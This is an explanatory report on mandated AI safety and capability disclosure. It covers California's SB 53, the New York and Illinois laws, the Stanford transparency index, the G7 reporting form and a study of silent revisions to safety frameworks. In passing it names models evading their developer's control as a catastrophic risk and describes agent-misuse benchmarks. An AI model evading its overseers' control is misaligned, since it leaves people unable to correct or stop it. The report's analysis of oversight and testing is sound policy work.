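# Mandatory Annual Safety and Capability Reporting by AI Developers

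## Who must report what, and how disclosure quality is judged

Mandatory safety and capability reporting requires companies that train advanced AI models to publish, or file with a government, an account of what the models can do and how the company manages the risks. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a requirement since September 2025. All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Only a handful of models now exceed that computing threshold, but analysts' projections in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* put the number at about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

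Lawmakers started with reporting largely because they know so little about AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench the wrong policy and regulating too late leaves the public exposed. Reports should ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandated transparency as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

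### What developers publish

Developers publish two main documents. A system card reports the developer's tests of a particular model and the safeguards around it. A safety framework is a standing document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what result counts as crossing a danger threshold, and what the company will do then. A recent example is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI released on the day the Illinois House passed that state's bill. According to Mondaq, OpenAI designed it to align with all three state laws.

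A system card usually mixes results from capability evaluations and safety evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the tester makes it try. For example, Cybench, which Stanford researchers published in 2024, consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. The model gets a command line and a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and it passes each exercise if it recovers a secret string. A safety evaluation measures how a model behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In AgentHarm, also from 2024, researchers give a model simulated tools, ask it to carry out 110 plainly malicious tasks such as fraud, and record whether it refuses.

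A model's capability and safety scores can vary independently. A model that can break into a server but refuses to do it for a criminal has an alarming capability score and a good safety score. Refusals can also distort a capability test, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. A low hacking score therefore means little unless readers know whether the tester had turned off the safeguards.

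### Four choices in a reporting duty

A legislature that wants reports has to settle when they fall due, who reads them, what they are about and what form they take.

A rule can require developers to report every year or whenever they release a model. Reporting at release gives buyers information when they need it, but it leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Annual reporting can cover internal models too, and all developers report their figures around the same time. However, some figures will be many months old, and developers often replace a model sooner than that.

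Reports can go to the public or to a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports at release with the EU AI Act, under which disclosures go directly to regulators. One law can use both routes. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that, while the state's bill was pending, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports and had developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Confidential filing lets a company include details that would help an attacker or a rival, but it prevents outsiders from judging the filing's quality or knowing whether the regulator used it.

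A reporting duty can apply to a company or to an individual model. A company-level document describes how a developer runs its safety work across everything it builds, while a model-level document gives results for one product and may omit the rest.

In its findings for *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The operative text sets no template, though, and a system card that contains the listed items counts as compliance. The European Commission, by contrast, issued a template in July 2025 for the training-data summary that developers of general-purpose models must post (Shen, Liu and colleagues, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026).

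No law in force in the United States in late November 2026 requires a single yearly safety and capability report that comes out on a fixed date, covers the company and all its major models, and gives test results in a common form. Several narrower duties recur. New York's begin in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and most of Illinois's begin in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. California's own agencies must also issue yearly publications, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

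| Recurring duty | State and start | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reviews its safety framework | California, January 2026; New York, January 2027; Illinois, January 2028 | At least yearly | California Legislature; National Law Review; National Law Review |
| Developer files summaries of risk from models in internal use | California, January 2026; New York, January 2027 | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule | California Legislature; National Law Review |
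| Independent auditor checks compliance with the framework | Illinois, January 2028 | Yearly | National Law Review |
| Developer states its corporate identity, ownership and contacts | Illinois, January 2027 | Yearly | National Law Review |
| State agencies publish anonymised incident reports and whistleblower summaries | California, January 2027 | Yearly | Fisher Phillips |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework once a year and update it "as appropriate". This review is easy to mistake for a yearly report, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the framework "annual", but a developer that changes nothing has nothing new to publish. The framework also describes a method rather than test results, which are published with each model. Illinois's audit is closer to a yearly report, but it checks whether the company followed its own framework, not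 how capable or safe its models are.

Federal proposals on audits, incident reports and testing before release have yet to become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors are rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the European Union's code for general-purpose models, developers report to the regulator on individual models.

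### The argument that mandates are unnecessary

Economists have a reason to doubt that disclosure needs a law. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually do so, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality.

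Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each developer knows its own score, and the public assumes that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers. If nobody publishes, the public assumes everyone scores 0.5, so any developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, the average among the silent falls to 0.25, so any developer above 0.25 gains by publishing too. The average then falls to 0.125, and this continues until only the lowest-scoring developer has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. If it happens in practice, a mandate adds little beyond the cost of enforcing it.

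The result is fragile because it depends on several conditions. Disclosure must be free. If publishing costs 0.1, a developer with safety *t* publishes only when *t* − 0.1 exceeds *t*/2, the average safety of the developers below it, so those under 0.2 stay silent. The audience must be able to check claims, since otherwise every developer will claim a 1. The audience must also infer that silent developers are less safe. If half the audience instead credits a silent developer with the overall average of 0.5, the bottom third stays silent. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the audience must also know that the seller has the information. If half the developers never ran the test, and the audience can't tell which ones, those with results below about 0.41 can stay silent too.

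These conditions do not fully hold for AI. The cost condition fails fairly clearly. Details of a dangerous test can help an attacker or a competitor, and California lets developers redact their documents for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, which suggests that disclosure can do harm. The checkability condition fails in part. An outsider can rerun a public benchmark on a public model but cannot rerun a confidential biology test on a version that the company never released. Dye's condition fails whenever a system card omits a test, because the reader cannot tell whether the developer left out an embarrassing result or never ran the test.

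The audience is probably the biggest problem for voluntary disclosure. Even a customer who correctly infers that a silent developer has bad results may not care, since most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers. Audiences also disagree about which results are bad. A high hacking score attracts a security firm and worries a regulator, so there is no single worst developer who would be the only one left silent after the others disclose.

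Before the laws, unravelling appears to have stopped partway. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that leading developers published safety frameworks without a legal duty, but judged that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" and listed subjects on which information was lacking, including safety practices and pre-release testing. Grossman and Milgrom's argument explains rather well why a company announces a record benchmark score at once, but it gives much less reason to expect prompt disclosure of a failed safeguard.

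### Five tests of disclosure quality

A mandate can produce plenty of reports and still leave readers no wiser, so "better disclosure" needs a definition. Disclosure quality has five parts.

- Completeness: the report covers every model and risk within the duty, including results that embarrass the developer.
- Accuracy: its figures and statements are true.
- Comparability: a difference between two reported figures reflects a difference between the things reported on, not between the ways of measuring. The software around a model during a test, its harness, can shift a score on its own.
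- Timeliness: the report arrives while its readers can still act on it.
- Checkability: someone outside the company could establish whether the report is true, by repeating a test or inspecting records.

A document can do well on some of these and badly on others. American nutrition labels are easy to compare because they have a fixed form, and easy to check because a laboratory can measure what is in the food. Yet when the Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. Even checkable labels need someone to check them, but the two federal agencies responsible for food labels later gave up random sampling, according to Shen and colleagues.

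The tests can also conflict with each other. A fixed form makes reports easier to compare, but a template written in 2026 has no section for a risk that researchers discover in 2027. Confidential annexes can make a report more complete for the regulator but leave the public version harder to check.

### Three gaps between a rule and its purpose

Shen and colleagues found three weaknesses in laws on training data disclosure. The same weaknesses can appear in safety reports.

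The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the content it requires. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data, requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. A person can't learn from that statement whether a developer trained on *her* data. She would need to query the dataset itself, which no current policy allows her to do. SB 53 has a different gap. The legislature wanted standardized reporting but required only "summaries" of risk assessments, with no list of tests.

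California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The likely route is the state's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules. Full disclosure can also invite a copyright suit, so a developer might rationally prefer the small fine. SB 53 is stronger because it puts the Attorney General in charge of enforcement and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Penalties of any size still depend on someone noticing that a report is wrong, and few government agencies employ people with the expertise to do so.

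Even a well-drafted and well-enforced rule can fail to change conduct, a problem known as the impact gap. Most large models learn from as much of the internet as their developers can collect, so a customer who objects to copyrighted training data may find no good alternative. Developers can also comply with phrases as vague as "publicly available online content". After American law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more products listed sesame, because over-reporting it is less risky for a company than leaving it out. A frontier developer could similarly attach the same broad warning to every model.

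### Whether mandated disclosure works at all

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure fails for reasons more fundamental than poor drafting. It depends on a long chain of unlikely events. Lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must supply it properly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. Each new form also competes with the others for people's attention. American federal home loans alone involve 50 different disclosure forms, which Shen and colleagues cite as one reason such forms do not curb predatory lending.

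Much of this concerns laypeople making unfamiliar decisions. Hardly any chatbot users will read a hundred-page system card, but the case for AI safety reports does not depend on their doing so. The realistic readers are regulators, researchers, journalists and large corporate customers, and Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for such intermediaries. This somewhat weakens the objection that disclosure overloads readers. The earlier steps, setting the requirements and reporting the results, remain as weak as before, because even an expert cannot use a result that the company omitted because the law did not require it, or that the company described misleadingly.

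Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer a conditional defence in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of 18 disclosure policies. They too found many that were ineffective or even counterproductive because of poor information and loopholes. A policy works, they argue, when the information changes what its users do, and companies notice that change and respond as the policy intended. They therefore agree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider about much of the record, but disagree about whether better design can fix the failures.

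For frontier AI, the standard for good disclosure depends on who uses the reports. A corporate buyer could choose the safer of two models if the figures are comparable and arrive before the contract is signed. A legislator can wait longer but needs accurate figures, since a new law may be based on them. The mandate would fail by Fung, Graham and Weil's criterion if neither would act differently after reading the reports, even if developers complied fully.

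## Voluntary disclosure under the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the G7 reporting form

AI developers published a good deal about their models before any law required it, and two projects show how much. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies also describe their risk management in their own words on the reporting form of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments set up, and nobody scores the answers. A mandate would achieve little unless it got more out of developers than these two projects did.

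### How the index awards points

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition, 34 concern the making of the model (training data, computing power, cost), 30 concern the model itself (capabilities, risks, safeguards, release) and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. For example, a developer earns the "risks evaluation" point if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release. The point does not depend on how good the results are, so a company could score 100 and still sell a dangerous model.

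The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards some points for less than full disclosure. For example, a developer that rents its computers can get credit on energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the cloud company that has it.

Two researchers independently score every company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgments and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then receives its draft scores and has a week to respond, though many exchanges run longer. These replies raised the average score by 9.7 points in 2025, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering the researchers.

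For the October 2023 edition of the index, the researchers searched the public documents of ten companies, and the average score was 37. For the next edition, six months later, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports against them, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Fourteen companies did, and the average rose to 58. Each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This shows that a standard questionnaire and a public ranking can get companies to disclose quite a lot without a law. It does not show that developers had become more open of their own accord, because the researchers had asked them for the information.

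### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell to 40.69 in December 2025. The scores below come from Wan and colleagues and from Stanford CRFM's index page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Writer |
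| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Google |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index researchers |

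Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the result but noted that the criteria had changed, a caveat that deserves more attention than the title.

Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop comes from the change in which companies were scored, rather than from any company becoming more secretive. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left after 2024 had averaged somewhere in the 60s. For the nine companies in both editions, the published scores imply a fall of only 5 or 6 points, to about 49. The six companies that have appeared in all three editions averaged about 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023.

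The researchers also changed most of the indicators, keeping only nine, adapting 36 from old ones and writing 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A developer could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Even the 5 or 6 points may therefore partly reflect the stricter indicators.

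Scores also depend on who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 in 2025, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. One reason is that a company can release information that no outsider could find. But the companies that didn't write reports also seem to be more secretive in general. On six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the model's weights are available, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that did.

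Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 reflects several of these changes. In 2024 it wrote its own report, on a model whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 it wrote no report, and the researchers scored it on a closed model. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to attribute to such changes, because Meta wrote its own report both times. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not disclose which behaviours the model should refuse, although it had done so for Llama 2.

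The clearest evidence of decline comes from comparing a company's answers to the same question in both years. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data. Neither did so in 2025. Wan and colleagues offer such cases as examples but do not calculate an average for the nine unchanged indicators, so no like-for-like score exists. Disclosure probably fell at most of the large developers, but by much less than 17 points.

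Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

The index's page still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest. Its researchers collected most of their information in mid-2025, before California's law took effect, so the scores reflect disclosure before the American mandates. Nobody has yet repeated the measurement with the mandates in force.

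### What developers keep to themselves

Developers disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects society. Companies earned 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, 26% for computing and 25% for usage. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy and water used, or the carbon emitted, in building their models.

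IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, despite the copyright lawsuits and competition that usually lead developers to withhold such details. Wan and colleagues infer that secrecy is largely a choice. This goes a little too far for frontier developers, the companies that the mandates target, because they have more to lose from openness than the companies at the top of the index. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer, which came second, put its own at $7–8 million. Models that cheap almost certainly fall far below the computing threshold in the state laws.

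Companies' safety reporting fits the economic argument that sellers volunteer good news. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations at release, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk evaluations. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results might be used in a lawsuit. Three companies published evidence that their safeguards work. Readers can check very little of the published results. Two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because overlap inflates scores.

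### Do signatories of the EU code disclose more?

Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, one way of complying with the AI Act, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not. The code is unlikely to explain the difference, because the companies and researchers prepared their reports in May and June 2025 and the code's rules took effect in August. Wan and colleagues also believe that the code had not influenced how much companies disclosed. Their paper acknowledges that Rishi Bommasani, who co-leads the index, helped to write the code.

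Selection is a better explanation, because a company that already documents its models thoroughly can sign with little extra work, while one that keeps poor records would have to change its practices. If so, the signatories would have scored higher even without a code.

The gap also depends heavily on which companies are included. Leaving out IBM shrinks it to about 4 points, while leaving out AI21 Labs instead, the only high scorer that did not sign, widens it to about 19. Thirteen companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. A better test would follow the same companies past August 2026, when penalties under the Act began to apply. Wan and colleagues expect the biggest improvement on training data, because the Act requires a public summary of it whether or not a developer signs the code.

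### One subject under 97 headings

Published information can still be hard to compare because developers label it differently. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards (short descriptions that accompany models) from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for licences.

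Most of these cards describe models far from the frontier, so the count of 947 is not a measure of reporting by the few large developers. Those developers' documents emphasise different subjects. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 has long sections on biological risk and outside testing, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasises environmental footprint and fine-tuning. To compare the models' safety, a reader first has to find a test of the same thing in each document.

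### The G7 form

The G7 governments hoped that a common form would make comparison easier. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched it for them in February 2025. The form has 39 questions in seven sections, covering subjects from risk evaluation and information security to the labelling of AI-generated content (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers and encourages companies to update them every year. This made the form the closest thing to an annual company-level safety report before the mandates.

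By late November 2025, 24 organisations had answered the G7 reporting form, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did a preparatory school in South Korea, but Meta and xAI did not. The form sets no page limit, and Bogen and colleagues list submissions of 10 pages from Anthropic, 30 from OpenAI and 60 from Microsoft.

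Differences in what the reports cover are a bigger problem than differences in length, because two companies can answer the same question truthfully about quite different things. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight answered as developers of AI and six as users of other companies' AI, while the rest mixed the two roles or took another approach. Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable".

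*G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports. It finds that larger technology firms tend to focus on risks to society as a whole, and that developers of highly capable models set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to the public publish system cards, while those that sell to businesses mostly disclose through contracts. Many companies label AI-generated content, but few have adopted technical tools such as watermarks. These findings rest on the companies' own accounts, and Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification.

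Several participants said that the exercise improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff. A mandate might have the same benefit, but better internal communication does not help readers outside the company.

Outsiders can compare the answers only by sorting them by hand, for instance by noting which companies mention outside testers or a capability threshold. Doing this thoroughly would produce something much like the Stanford index, but participants strongly object to ranking, which they told the OECD could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. Microsoft's conduct fits this worry, since it declined to take part in the 2025 index yet filed the longest G7 report. But Amazon, Google and OpenAI wrote reports for both, and the public score may well have encouraged IBM to disclose so much. Organisers of a voluntary scheme have to weigh comparability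 against participation. A legislature has more freedom to prioritise comparability because developers cannot decline a legal duty.

The OECD (2026) released a second version of the form in May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI, which should remove some of the confusion over roles. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, pledged to complete it. Reports filed by 1 September 2026 go into the next review. The OECD's announcement does not mention common tests or an independent check of the answers.

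### Why raters disagree

Few people will read all these documents, so many will rely on ratings, which conflict. Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models for the completeness of their documentation, and xAI was among the best providers at about 80%. On the Stanford index, xAI tied for the lowest score, with 14 out of 100.

Investors face the same problem with ratings of corporate sustainability. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (agencies measured the same subject differently), 38% to scope (agencies rated different subjects) and only 6% to weight (agencies gave the subjects different importance). Berg and his colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a firm seemed to influence its scores on particular subjects.

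The same three causes help explain the difference between xAI's scores, but different weights alone cannot fully explain it. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their total to safety evaluations and critical risks. The Stanford researchers gave xAI no points for risks or for safeguards built into the model. If Mamirov and colleagues had judged the safety documents equally harshly, xAI could have scored at most 55%.

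The gap probably arises because the two teams read different documents and measured them differently. The Stanford team scored Grok 3, which it selected in May 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1, which deal at length with refusals and misuse. Part of the gap may therefore reflect real improvement at xAI. The scoring methods also differ a great deal. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models label search results as detailed, mentioned or absent and used the majority label, which cost under $3 in total. Their description of the method is a little careless (they count 23 subsections, but their scoring table lists 36), so the 80% is less reliable than the Stanford figure.

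The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades how well companies manage risk, whereas the Stanford index counts what they disclose. No company has scored above a D on preparation for existential risk in two consecutive editions. The institute credits Meta with a fairly comprehensive safety framework but objects that the threshold for action is too high. Meta would not lose a point for this on the Stanford index, which gives the same credit for any published threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is narrower, applying 65 weighted criteria to what 12 companies promise in their frameworks. Because these ratings measure different things, a company could do well on one and badly on another.

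It is fairly harmless for ratings to cover different subjects if readers know what each one covers, but measuring the same subject differently is worse because two raters can use the same word for different things. If AI ratings disagree for the same reasons as sustainability ratings, a law that lists the subjects of a report but lets each developer choose its own tests will leave the largest source of disagreement in place.

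## California's frontier AI law in its first year

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a law of this kind, and it lets developers set the danger thresholds and choose the safeguards as well. It was the first of the state laws to take effect, on 1 January 2026, so it provides the earliest American evidence on whether a mandate gets AI developers to disclose more.

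### The duties, and who sees the results

The table follows the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | At all times | The public |
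| Review the framework | Large developers | At least once a year | Nobody outside, unless the framework changes |
| Publish a changed framework and a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with risk results from large ones | At or before release | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
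| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

In its report at release, a smaller frontier developer only has to give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It does not have to report how dangerous the model is. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps it took under its framework.

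The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a smaller danger that it finds.

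The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. But the statute only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. The developer's promises then become binding, because failing to comply with its own framework violates the law. The Attorney General can seek penalties for that, as well as for late or missing documents, unreported incidents and materially misleading statements, except statements made reasonably and in good faith.

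A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

The public has no right to see the confidential filings, because the statute exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, the law journalists normally use to request state documents. The state's yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowing, which go to the Legislature and the Governor from January 2027, must be anonymised. There are so few frontier developers that officials may find it hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing whose model was involved. The statute doesn't require even an anonymised report on the summaries of internal risk,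 so the public may never learn anything from them.

### How often developers change their promises without saying so

No new edition of the Stanford index is available, so the best available evidence on the law's effect concerns revisions to safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether readers can tell from a developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, which promises changed.

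Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had revised theirs, tracing 710 commitments. A change counts as material if it adds a commitment or alters an existing one's scope, its threshold, who is responsible for it, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a test result. Zhu classified each material change as announced, partly announced or silent. A change is announced if the developer identified it and its direction in its account, partly announced if the developer named the commitment or type of commitment but not what happened to it, and silent if the developer did not mention it.

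The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes when it replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, with the second. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share left unannounced is 24 ÷ 42, or 0.57, if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate), and 10 ÷ 42, or 0.24, if they count as announced (the lenient rate). In the first version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference.

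| Revision | After SB 53 took effect? | Material changes | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | No | 79 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | No | 42 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | No | 32 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Yes | 27 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Yes | 86 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
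| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Yes | 81 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | Yes | 21 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Yes | 24 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | | 392 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The other four pairs all come from xAI. Zhu leaves them out of the rates because xAI published no account of its revisions to compare with the changes. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate from 64% to about 71%. Half of those changes came in a June 2026 revision, when SB 53 already required a justification for any material modification. The statute does not define "material modification", but a revision with 44 material changes and no explanation probably does not meet that requirement, unless xAI published an explanation that Zhu missed.

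Disclosure of revisions shows no sign of improvement under the law. The strict rate was 0.60 for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 0.67 for the five after it. By Zhu's counts, the lenient rate also rose, from 0.23 to 0.35. These figures don't show that the law made disclosure worse, because mostly different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while Google DeepMind's fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Eight revisions are too few to reveal the law's effect, and Zhu makes no causal claim.

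Zhu attributes the lack of improvement to SB 53 requiring the wrong document. The law requires a justification of why a framework changed, and a company can write a good one without listing what changed. The strict rate tended to be lower where the developer listed more separate changes, but it had little relation to the length of the account.

The only complete record of changes was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic published one for its revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it showed all five material changes. The two written summaries published with it did not fully identify two of those changes. Anthropic published no redline for its much bigger revision from 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change, which a redline would do automatically.

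Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not measure how much weaker the frameworks have become. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Some weakenings may be sensible corrections to rules that did not work.

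More worryingly, developers were quieter about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. This need not mean that developers were hiding anything, because the people who write a changelog may simply be keener to describe the new safeguards they worked on. Either way, someone who reads only the changelogs will get too favourable an impression of the revisions.

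The study has serious limits. Zhu, its sole author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks on it, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. When two further Claude models sorted a sample of changes as announced, partly announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu's final codes scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects only the strict rate, so the lenient rate of 30% is more reliable than the strict rate of 64%. Both rates count individual commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

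### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has questioned whether OpenAI keeps its promises. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it assigns the model a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards OpenAI must apply.

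The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards have no sections matching the four risks.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework explained how its practices aligned with particular legal requirements. OpenAI published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in that framework's highest category for cyber risk. Readers could therefore learn how dangerous OpenAI considered Astra's hacking ability, which answers part of the complaint but not the part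 about loss of control, a risk that the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project.

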